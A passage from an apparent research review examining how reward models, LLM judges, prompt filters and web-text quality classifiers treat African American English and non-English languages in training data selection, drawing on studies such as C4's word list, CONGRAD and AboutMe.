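where ρ is the correlation between the scores of the two versions. A paired effect size of 0.5 equals a shift of 0.5 if the correlation is 0.5, but a shift of only 0.22 if it is 0.9. A good answer usually gets a high score in both versions, so the correlation may well be high, and a large paired effect may then mean a modest loss of data.

Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a model on data that a reward model had selected. Their results show that reward scores depend on dialect, but do not show how much data a developer would lose in practice or whether the resulting assistant would serve speakers of African American English less well.

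### Language models as judges

Many developers get scores by prompting a general-purpose language model instead. The evidence on this method is more consistent. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated text in African American English as less professional and its writers as less educated, and 18 also rated it as more toxic. A lower rating for professional tone may describe the style fairly, but a developer who includes it in a quality score would turn it into a selection rule against the dialect.

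Dialect bias can depend on whether a model sees texts separately or side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally rated African American English worse, and the gap was larger when they saw both versions of a tweet at once. Language model judges also see two answers at once when they label preference pairs. The tweets came from 2,019 of the human-written pairs on which Mire and colleagues got mixed results, so a language model judge may still be biased on texts where a reward model shows no clear dialect gap. However, rating the traits of a tweet is a different task from rating how helpful an answer is.

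### Whose opinions get high scores

Paired texts have the same content, so they can't show whether reward models favour some groups' opinions over others'. An earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025), gave seven reward models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. It converted the models' scores for the options into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

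The match between the percentages and people's answers depended mostly on the reward model. But the order of the groups, from best to worst match, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was especially consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but much less consistent for ethnic groups (0.30). The percentages best matched the answers of people from the American South who had less formal education. Describing a group in the prompt barely changed the match with that group's views.

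A cutoff on answers about politics or society might therefore favour similar views whichever of these reward models a developer chose. Yang did not test this on answers written by members of the groups. Yang also collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### Should both versions get the same score?

Researchers define fairness in reward models differently. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) requires average scores to be about equal across groups when the true quality is equal. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead requires a reward model to rank answers correctly at the same rate for each group. A model can meet one definition and fail the other. If it lowers every score in a dialect by the same amount, average scores become unequal across groups, but the ranking within the dialect doesn't change. If it ranks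 the dialect's answers at random but gets their average score right, it meets the first definition and fails the second.

Picking the best of several answers in one dialect requires only that the reward model rank them correctly, but applying a single cutoff to the whole pool also requires the scores themselves to be correct.

It is less clear that an answer in African American English should always score as high as the same answer in mainstream English. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), 12 university students who regularly used African American English rated text chatbots. They rated the chatbot that wrote in mainstream English highest on every measure, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Chatbots with the most dialect features, many of them respellings, got the lowest ratings. Eight students rated spoken chatbots, and the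 highest-rated one used mainstream wording with an African American voice.

The participants were a small group of students at one university. Language models had translated the chatbots' replies into the dialect, so the students may have disliked a poor imitation more than the dialect itself. By contrast, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites studies in which Black users felt hurt when a model corrected their dialect and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect.

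These findings suggest treating prompts and answers differently. A user who asks a question in African American English should get an equally good answer, so there is a strong case for giving the same answer the same score whichever dialect the question is in. Giving equal scores to answers that differ only in dialect is a reasonable default when the user hasn't expressed a preference. If the user asks for a particular dialect, or wants text edited without losing its voice, the reward model should give higher scores to answers in the requested dialect or the dialect of the original text.

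## Filtering preference data and training prompts across languages

A reward model's scores can shift between languages as well as between dialects, and the usual training method does little to prevent this. For a preference pair with prompt *x*, better answer *w* and worse answer *l*, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

Here *r* is the score, and σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that *w* is better. Because only this difference matters, adding two points to every answer to a Hindi prompt would not change the training loss, so a score of 3 need not mean the same in Hindi as in English.

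As with dialects, a constant shift in one language's scores affects which answers pass a global threshold, but not which answer scores best for each prompt. Some developers instead filter on the margin, the gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair. The shift cancels out of the margin, but margins still depend on how widely scores vary in each language. If a reward model's scores vary half as much in Thai as in English, Thai margins will be about half as large, and fewer Thai pairs will pass the filter.

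### Reward model rankings in ten languages

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each written in a language of the culture it covers. For every question, the model had to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for four of the ten best models.

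| Reward model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 71.5 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 80.7 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.9 | 74.9 | 69.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

INF-ORM ranked first of the ten models in English but last in Vietnamese, so a developer who chose a reward model by its English results would have picked a poor one for Vietnamese. The first two models in the table are general-purpose language models used as judges, and the other two are dedicated reward models, so the type of model may explain part of the pattern.

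A reward model's score on a translated English test is a poor predictor of how well an assistant trained with it will handle cultural questions. Zhang and colleagues trained the same assistant once with each of 17 reward models, then tested each version on cultural questions. The reward models' scores on the team's own test explained more than 60% of the variation in results, while their scores on a translated English test explained less than 10%.

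The researchers also translated answers into other languages, left the prompts unchanged, and measured how much the scores changed. One reward model, built on Qwen, was most consistent when the prompt was in Chinese. Two others, built on Llama and Gemma, were most consistent when it was in English. The researchers suspect that consistency depends on the mix of languages in pretraining, which they describe as mostly Chinese for Qwen and mostly English for the other two. They did not test this by varying the mix, and the three models differ in other ways.

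An answer in a different language from its prompt may also deserve a lower score, since most users want a reply in their own language. To test whether one cutoff is fair to two languages, a developer would have to translate the prompt and answer together and compare the two versions' scores.

### CONGRAD: keeping pairs that agree across languages

Li, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *CONGRAD*, filter preference pairs without comparing scores between languages. They started from 1,000 AlpaGasus prompts and divided them equally between English and nine other languages, using Google Translate for the nine. Training ran for five rounds:

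1. The model writes four answers to each prompt and scores each one from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers form a pair, unless their scores are the same.
2. In the first round, the model trains on all the pairs with direct preference optimization, with a penalty for long answers. During training, the program keeps a running average of the gradient for each language. This is the direction in which that language's pairs push the model.
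3. The program compares these averages two at a time. If the gradient *g* of one language points against the gradient *G* of another (*g·G* < 0), it removes the conflicting part by replacing *g* with *g* − (*g·G* ÷ |*G*|²)*G*. It then adds up the adjusted gradients of all ten languages to get a shared direction.
4. In the next round, the model makes new pairs. The program computes the gradient of each pair and its cosine similarity to the shared direction, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for an unrelated one. It keeps the top half of the pairs *in each language*, trains on them, and repeats the process.

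Full gradients would take too much memory, so the program stored compressed versions, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. The whole procedure took about 10% longer than training without the filter.

GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers, averaged over the ten languages.

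| Pairs used for training | Llama 3 8B, round 5 | Gemma 2 2B, round 4 | Gemma 2 2B, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Random half | 66.3% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| Half with the largest score margins | 70.6% | 67.7% | 61.8% |
| Half that agree most (CONGRAD) | 73.2% | 69.2% | 66.4% |
| Half that agree least | 64.3% | 54.4% | 56.3% |

In all ten languages, CONGRAD did better with Llama than training on all pairs. However, just keeping the pairs with the largest margins achieved about 60% of the average gain. Li and colleagues think large margins help because a small model's scores are noisy, and a large gap is more likely to reflect a real difference in quality.

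CONGRAD also improved Llama's results when the researchers added four languages that the model supports poorly. In Slovak, for example, the win rate was 78.8% with CONGRAD and 68.0% without a filter.

### How many pairs each language kept

The top-half rule is a group threshold because it sets a separate similarity cutoff for each language. Every language keeps 50% of its pairs, so the rule doesn't change each language's share of the data. The earlier rule, which discards pairs with tied scores, does change those shares.

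An earlier version of the paper, *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), compares the pairs that the margin filter and the agreement filter kept in Llama's second round, and gives the overlap expected by chance for each language. The counts follow from that overlap, because two filters that each keep a random half of *n* pairs will share *n*/4 on average. The expected overlap was 15 for English, so English had 60 pairs before filtering and 30 after. For Arabic it was 22.5, so Arabic had 90 pairs before and 45 after. The other eight languages kept between 36 and 43 pairs each, and all ten together kept 394.

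Each language had started with 100 prompts. English had already lost 40 of them, the most of any language, and Arabic only 10. Ties are the likely cause, because Llama follows instructions best in English, and four good answers to a prompt can easily all get the same whole-number score. A rule with no language criterion apparently kept only two thirds as many prompts in English as in Arabic.

### Could agreement remove what is particular to one language?

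CONGRAD protects each language's share, but it can still change what the model learns within a language. In one example from Li and colleagues, a Chinese prompt asks for a description of a special dinner. The preferred answer described a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's secret recipe, and the rejected one described a fantasy banquet with roast beef. The filter flagged this pair for removal because its gradient differed from the shared direction, though the researchers consider the pair valid data. It also flagged an English pair whose preferred answer used puns to advertise an ice cream shop.

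A pair can rank low without conflicting with other languages. Suppose each of ten languages has a gradient that is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, and all these parts are equal in length and at right angles to one another. No two languages conflict, so the program leaves the gradients as they are. Their sum contains ten copies of the shared part and one copy of each language's own part. A pair that teaches only the shared part has a cosine similarity of 10/√110, or 0.95, to this sum, while a pair that teaches only something particular to Chinese has a similarity of 1/√110, or 0.10. The Chinese pair harms no other language, but it would be among the first removed, and adding more languages would lower its score further.

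The two published examples don't show how often this happens. The win rates suggest that what the filter removed mattered less than what it kept, at least for the test prompts. But most of those prompts had equivalents in the other languages, so they may not have tested much local knowledge. Training Llama on the pairs that agreed least gave a better result in English than CONGRAD did (60.1% compared with 57.1%), but with Gemma the result was much worse (52.4% compared with 63.5%).

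Arabic is another possible exception. A Llama model trained only on 1,000 Arabic prompts had a win rate of 71.3% in Arabic, compared with 65.2% for CONGRAD. In the other nine languages, CONGRAD beat training on that language alone. Since CONGRAD had only 100 Arabic prompts, the Arabic result may be due to the amount of data rather than the filter. To test whether the filter removes local content, a developer could have native speakers label a sample of pairs as local or general, then compare what share of each kind the filter keeps.

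### CM-Align: English answers as the reference

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses English answers to decide which answers in other languages are good. The model writes 30 answers to the same question in each of five languages. The English answer that agrees most with the other English answers becomes the reference. In every language, the answer closest to this reference becomes the preferred one, and the furthest becomes the rejected one.

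The measure of closeness depends on the task. For mathematics, it checks whether the final answers match. For code, it combines two measures of program similarity. For general instructions, it uses text vectors to compare the meanings of the answers.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the English reference in mathematics was correct 90.8% of the time, compared with 81.0% for a randomly chosen English answer. About 92% of the resulting pairs had a correct preferred answer and a wrong rejected one. The table shows this model's results averaged over all the languages tested, including some not in the training data.

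| Task | Before training | Random pairs | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (10 languages) | 58.8% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| Code (7 languages) | 29.4% | 29.1% | 47.4% |
| General instructions (7 languages), win rate against GPT-3.5 | 33.6% | 32.6% | 42.8% |

CM-Align only compares answers to the same question, so it doesn't matter whether scores are higher in one language than in another. The method suits mathematics especially well because a correct answer is the same in every language. In the special dinner example, selecting for closeness to an English answer could work against the dumplings even more directly than selecting for agreement between ten languages. But CM-Align nearly doubled Llama's win rate on general instructions in Chinese, from 14.7% to 29.2%, on a test whose creators had adapted the questions to each language, so any loss of local content evidently didn't cancel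 the gains.

### M-DaQ: a multilingual scorer with a place for variety

*M-DaQ* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a scorer to select example answers instead of preference pairs. The training data shows what a good answer looks like in each of 18 languages, with about 2,300 Alpaca examples per language that experts had revised. The scorer learned to score the revised answers above the originals, which contained factual errors, awkward translations and details that didn't suit the local culture.

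M-DaQ first takes the examples with the highest scores. It then goes down the rest of the list and takes the best example from each topic cluster not yet covered. By default, it takes six examples for quality for every one for variety.

Zhao and colleagues compared a Llama 3 8B model trained on the M-DaQ selection with one trained on the full data. In automatic comparisons across the 18 languages, the M-DaQ model's win rate averaged 60.2% to 62.9%, depending on the test. These figures count ties as wins, so they overstate the advantage. If two models were equally good and tied 20% of the time, each would have a win rate of 60%. Human experts favoured the M-DaQ model more clearly and noticed better local phrasing and detail. Its average win rates in their comparisons were 78% to 85% in six languages, also counting ties.

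If a developer sorts examples from all languages in one list, the first stage still applies a single score cutoff to every language, and M-DaQ's training objective does not ensure that scores are comparable between languages. Examples in a low-scoring language could then be selected mainly through the variety stage, which supplies one seventh of the selection. Sorting each language separately would avoid this, but the developer would have to decide how many examples each language gets.

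### Prompts the model always solves or always fails

Reinforcement learning can also filter training prompts. In a common method called GRPO, training favours answers that score above the average of the group written for the same prompt. If the answers are all right or all wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt at that step. DAPO, a training method from 2025, discards such prompts and draws new ones until the batch is full. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes an open model for business use trained with a similar filter.

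Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability *p* on each attempt. With eight independent attempts, the prompt survives with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The table also gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure, using a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

| Pass rate | Prompts kept with 8 attempts | Prompts kept with 16 attempts | Average attempts needed for a success and a failure |
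|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% | 3 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% or 90% | 57% | 81% | 10 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 20 |
| 2% or 98% | 15% | 28% | 50 |

A batch of difficult prompts might be half English and half Yoruba, with the model solving each English prompt 50% of the time and each Yoruba prompt 2% of the time. After the filter, Yoruba would make up only 13% of the prompts. On an easy batch, with pass rates of 98% in English and 50% in Yoruba, English would fall to 13% instead. A language the model handles poorly therefore loses most of its prompts when the tasks are hard for the model, which is likely when a developer chooses tasks that challenge it in English.

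A language's average pass rate isn't enough to predict how many of its prompts the filter will remove. If the model always solves half the prompts in a language and never solves the other half, the average is 50% but the filter removes them all.

These prompts would teach nothing even if they stayed in the batch, because a group with identical scores gives no signal. The filter gives their places to other prompts, which will more often be in languages with middling pass rates. *Yuan3.0 Flash* fills some of these places by repeating the surviving prompts with the highest pass rates, which would tend to favour the model's stronger languages.

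The effect of filtering on a language also depends on whether discarded prompts can return. In *ReNCE* (2026), a prompt that is too hard now can return once the model improves. *DuraS2ST* (2026), on speech translation, filters once before training, using eight attempts per prompt, and keeps only prompts of medium difficulty and a few easy ones. Under that rule, prompts discarded because the model starts out weak in a language would stay out even if the model improved. More attempts per prompt would keep some of them in, but as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, a developer has to spend compute generating answers before finding out that a prompt is useless.

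### What researchers have measured

The effect on languages is derived from the formula, not measured. The closest measurements concern difficulty and the accuracy of automatic checkers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts passed the filter. Prompts classed as unlearnable contributed to an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 5.3 for easy prompts.

The pass rate the filter uses also depends on the program that checks the answers. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models 80 school mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, with eight attempts at each. A checker that required an exact match rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, compared with 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had the right number inside angle brackets. The checker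 rejected most of the other two models' correct answers in English, because those models formatted their answers differently.

Suppose that Qwen3-8B solves a hard Japanese problem 5% of the time, and that the checker rejects 64.2% of those correct solutions at random. The apparent pass rate falls to 1.8%, and the chance that at least one of eight attempts passes, which keeps the problem in the data, falls from 34% to 13%. For a problem that the model nearly always solves, the errors would instead keep it in the data, but training would then penalize correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found that a checker that ignores formatting and compares the numbers would recover about 95% of the rejected Japanese answers.

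Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, describe how the filter changed the training mixture of a model for English and eight Indian languages. They divide the data by type of task, but the same formula works for languages:

share after the filter ∝ planned share × fraction of prompts with mixed scores

They could not calculate the actual shares because their surviving logs did not identify the discarded prompts, but two figures allow an estimate. In a set of instruction-following tasks in Indian languages, the spread of scores was below a small threshold in 44% of all groups and in 39% of the groups whose scores were not all identical. These figures imply that about 8% of the groups had identical scores. The loss was probably this small because the tasks gave partial credit, for example for meeting three of five requirements, which makes ties less likely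 than right-or-wrong scoring does.

Raj and colleagues also found that gains in English need not carry over to Indian languages. They trained one version of the model on mathematics, structured outputs, office tools and multiple-choice questions, with no reward for answering in the right language. Its score for finding answers in a passage rose by 11.7 points in English but fell by 19.3 in the Indian languages. A second version added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages and a reward for using the right script. It more than recovered the loss but scored about 13 points lower than the first on a coding test. The two versions differed in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new reward.

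### The language shares that developers publish

The published share of data in languages other than English varies widely with the purpose of the model. Raj and colleagues' supervised data is 64% English and 36% Indian languages. General-purpose recipes usually include far less non-English data. Olmo 3's multilingual shares are below 5%, and Zhao and colleagues cite 3.01% for the example answers of Llama 3 (2024). The categories don't match exactly, since a dataset labelled as code or chat can also contain other languages.

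These are shares of the data that developers prepared, and reinforcement learning can use a very different mix. If prompts had the same 64-to-36 split, with pass rates of 50% in English and 2% in the Indian languages, the filter would reduce the Indian languages' share from 36% to about 8%. Logging the language of every discarded prompt would let developers publish each language's share both before and after filtering.

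## Word lists and quality classifiers applied to web text

Researchers know more about discarded web pages than about discarded training prompts. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes regular snapshots of the web, so anyone can run a filter on one and see what it removes. Google researchers made C4, one of the best-studied filtered corpora, from the April 2019 snapshot to train a model called T5.

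### The C4 word list

C4's makers kept only lines that ended in punctuation and had at least three words, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page containing any entry on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without the word list. The list removed 7.6% of the documents, cutting the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but it removed 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those kept. Long documents have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a 400-word page would pass 96% of the time and a 10,000-word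 page 37% of the time.

The losses differed much more between varieties of English, which the researchers identified with a classifier.

| Variety assigned by the classifier | Documents removed by the list | Retention rate relative to White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.72 |
| Other | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 1.00 |

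The first two varieties do not meet the four-fifths rule. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were labeled White-aligned and 0.07% African American English. But African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents before the word list was applied, so the list explains little of its rarity.

To see what else the list removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be harmless. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but a considerable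 share were not. Toxicity classifiers can also react to identity terms, although they learn from labelled examples instead of matching words.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web data. Text can be hateful without containing any listed word, and some listed words are inoffensive in context, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

The 42% figure covers only the word list. C4's other cleaning rules had already cut 1.1 billion English pages to 395 million, and the study did not break down this much larger loss by dialect. The punctuation rule seems likely to remove a lot of informal writing.

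### How the classifier assigns a dialect

The classifier comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with 59.2 million location-tagged tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013. They looked up census figures for the neighbourhood each tweet came from, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people, then averaged the percentages of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents across each user's tweets.

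The model then learned four lists of word frequencies, one for each census category. It treats each tweet as a mixture of words from the four lists, in proportions assumed to be close to the make-up of the author's neighbourhood. A word that appears mostly in tweets from Black neighbourhoods therefore gets a high frequency in the Black-aligned list. For a new document, the model estimates how much of the text comes from each list. Dodge and colleagues gave each document the label with the highest probability.

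On tweets, the Black-aligned list matched what linguists know about African American English. Of 31 respellings that reflect its pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as likely in this list as in the others. Tweets by users with mostly Black-aligned language also contained habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", about 12 times as often as tweets by users with mostly white-aligned language.

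The Hispanic label is less trustworthy, so the 32% removal rate needs more caution than the 42% rate. When Blodgett and colleagues used only two categories, Spanish words ended up in the Black-aligned list. With four categories, they moved to the "Asian" list, together with words from other foreign languages. The researchers weren't sure what the Hispanic and Asian lists represented, and they left users whose tweets drew heavily on either list out of the tweet collections they released.

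The model also processes each word separately, so it can't detect the missing verb in "He at home", because every word in the sentence is ordinary. Some of its strongest markers of African American English are disguised swear words, and people who write those may well write the undisguised ones too. The classifier and the C4 list may therefore partly respond to the same vocabulary. If so, the 42% would be too high for a recipe or a sermon written in the dialect.

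### Quality classifiers and school newspapers

A word list only determines which pages to reject. A quality classifier, like Olmo 3's, scores every page by its estimated probability of belonging to a reference set of supposedly good text rather than to the ordinary web.

OpenAI filtered web text for GPT-3 with a quality classifier. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from its published description. Their reference set had 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, many of them news pages. On new text, the classifier correctly distinguished reference text from ordinary web text 91.7% of the time.

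The researchers used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, which they could link to census and school data. They then estimated the effect of each local characteristic on a newspaper's average score while holding the others constant. The table applies their estimates to some large differences between schools.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (percentage points) |
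|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | 6.9 |
| 40 points more adults with a college degree | 2.4 |
| Home values four times as high | 2.0 |
| Four times as many students | 1.2 |

A school with all four advantages would score 12.5 points higher. But these characteristics, together with the type of school and the number of students per teacher, explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

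The subject of an article mattered more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. The comparison between schools did not control for subject, so newspapers in rich or urban areas may have scored higher partly because they covered different subjects.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with human judgments of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores, so raising the cutoff would not select more accurate news. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' grades and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially high. Poetry and drama that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than amateur fan fiction.

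### AboutMe: ten filters compared

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their creators. They extracted each site's topic and its creators' social roles and country from these descriptions, then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Four were quality classifiers that differed only in their reference sets, and four were language detectors. Of the other two, one scored text by how predictable it was to a model trained on Wikipedia, and one was a set of simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model.

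The researchers tested the filters that give scores in two ways: keeping only the top 10% of pages, and removing only the bottom 10%. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, each topic would keep about 10% of its pages in the first test and lose about 10% in the second. The table shows the topics with the most extreme rates for six filters.

| What the filter compares pages with | Topic with the highest share in the top 10% | Topic with the highest share in the bottom 10% |
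|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages cited on Wikipedia | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia (classifier) | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |
| Wikipedia (predictability) | Law (24%) | Women's fashion (24%) |
| English text (fastText detector) | Blogs (22%) | Women's fashion (21%) |

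Changing the reference set changed which topics the filter favoured. The classifier and the predictability score ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of 0.38), even when both used Wikipedia as the reference. Gopher's rules, which check features such as length, repetition and common English words, removed 47% of pages on women's fashion sites but only 19% on legal sites. Pages from such low-scoring topics often listed products and had probably relied on pictures. Rules like these also need different cutoffs in other languages, and *FineWeb2* (2025) sets them separately for each one.

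The filters' topic preferences extended to occupations. When Reddit-linked pages were the reference, 43% of game developers' pages scored in the top 10%, while 31% of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom 10%. All five quality scorers gave slightly lower scores to pages from people in less prestigious occupations. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organizations can pay for editing.

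Regional differences were mostly smaller. Gopher's rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. One language detector, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, partly because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and similar products, a topic with low scores. But after the researchers adjusted for topic and length, pages from Asia still had the lowest scores from all four detectors. Some of these pages were in two languages, and others were in English but full of product, personal and place names that confused the detectors.

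A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. This is consistent with the newspaper study, which compared communities within one country, but it is evidence against the idea that filters favour rich places everywhere. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, so they didn't measure how the losses add up when a developer applies several.

### Twelve corpora and sixteen filters

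The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still cites both studies as evidence that quality filters exclude communities. In *Data Caricatures*, an audit more recent than either study, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the tweet-based classifier to search for African American English in 12 corpora, including several newer than C4.

| Corpus | Share of documents labelled African American English |
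|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered pool from which developers can make their own selection, has the highest share of documents labelled African American English. FineWeb-Edu is selected from FineWeb with one of the strictest filters, a classifier for educational content. Dividing FineWeb-Edu's share by FineWeb's gives a rough estimate that a document labelled African American English was about one thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass this filter.

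In the audit, Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents with the label before the word list was applied and 280,604 after, a loss of 37%. That is close to the 42% in the older C4 result, though both counts depend on the same classifier.

To test filters directly, the team took documents from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American English, and an equal number it rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned English. They ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on both sets. Thirteen gave the African American English documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used only Wikipedia as their example of good text. This may be because a Wikipedia classifier gives high scores to pages about music, as AboutMe showed, and many of the African American English documents may have been about music.

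As with the reward models, a gap in average scores doesn't show how much data a filter would remove. Length may also explain some of the gap that Deas and colleagues found, because the White-aligned documents were about 54% longer on average than the other set. Gururangan and colleagues found that doubling an opinion piece's length raised its GPT-3 filter score by about 9 points, so a 54% difference would add 5 or 6 points by itself under that filter.

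### Lyrics, imitation and the choice of sources

Keeping more of the documents labelled African American English would not necessarily teach a model how people use the dialect. In C4, about 12% of the documents with that label shared a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. These lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people write to chatbots in that style.

Three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology also read samples from C4. They judged that 51% of the texts in which they found features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-made. Others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements, or from forum users exaggerating it.

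The readers thought that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to write. These figures are weak evidence, because the readers agreed with each other about stereotypes no more often than expected by chance, and about appropriateness only slightly more often.

In a second test, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets, all in African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the conversations the highest scores. This suggests that filters would keep more everyday speech if the corpora contained it, but conversation transcripts are rare on the web. The researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. The test can't show how much more, because it included no conversations, lyrics or tweets in mainstream English for comparison.

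The two explanations also apply to different figures. Sources can explain why the dialect is only 0.18% of a lightly filtered pool, but not the fall from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu, because both contain pages from the same crawl.

### How reliable are the dialect labels?

The same readers checked whether documents with the label contained any recognizable feature of African American English.

| Classifier's probability for African American English | Documents in C4 | Share in which readers found features |
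|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| 90% or more | 120 | 23.0% |

When the results are weighted by the number of documents, the readers found features of the dialect in about 42%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The labels became less reliable as the classifier became more confident. That makes sense for a model that looks at single words, because a real sentence in the dialect contains many ordinary words such as "the" and "my", which lower the probability, while a list of rappers' names contains none.

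The test of 16 filters used only RedPajama-v2 documents with at least an 80% probability of being in dialect. In C4, readers found dialect features in just 30% of such documents. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test is seriously flawed because it mostly compared keyword lists with mainstream prose, and a good filter should score the lists lower. The comparison between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would have the same flaw, since an educational filter would remove nearly all such lists.

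Labelling errors leave the C4 word list's true removal rate for dialect documents very uncertain. Suppose only 40% of the documents labelled as dialect were really in the dialect, and the list removed 42% of all labelled documents. The removal rate for the real dialect documents would depend on how many of the mislabelled ones the list removed.

| Removal rate for wrongly labelled documents | Implied removal rate for documents really in the dialect |
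|---|---|
| 6.2% (as for White-aligned English) | 96% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 60% | 15% |

The readers found African American English more often among the labelled documents that the word list had removed than among those it had kept. The list must therefore have removed correctly labelled documents at a higher rate than wrongly labelled ones, which rules out cases like the one in the last row. By this evidence, the list removed more than 42% of the correctly labelled documents.

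The classifier also misses some documents in African American English, such as those that use dialect grammar with ordinary spelling, and neither study estimated how many. About 380 million documents had the White-aligned label before the word list was applied. If one in 1,000 of these was really in African American English, the classifier missed 380,000 documents, about twice as many as it found correctly. If the list removed 6.2% of the missed documents and 42% of the correctly labelled ones, the overall removal rate for the dialect would be about 18%, which is nearly three times the rate for White-aligned English but far below 42%.

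The 42% is best read as the share of pages removed among web pages whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods. Measuring the loss for the dialect itself would require its speakers to label a random sample of unfiltered pages, including those classified as mainstream.

### What a quality score measures

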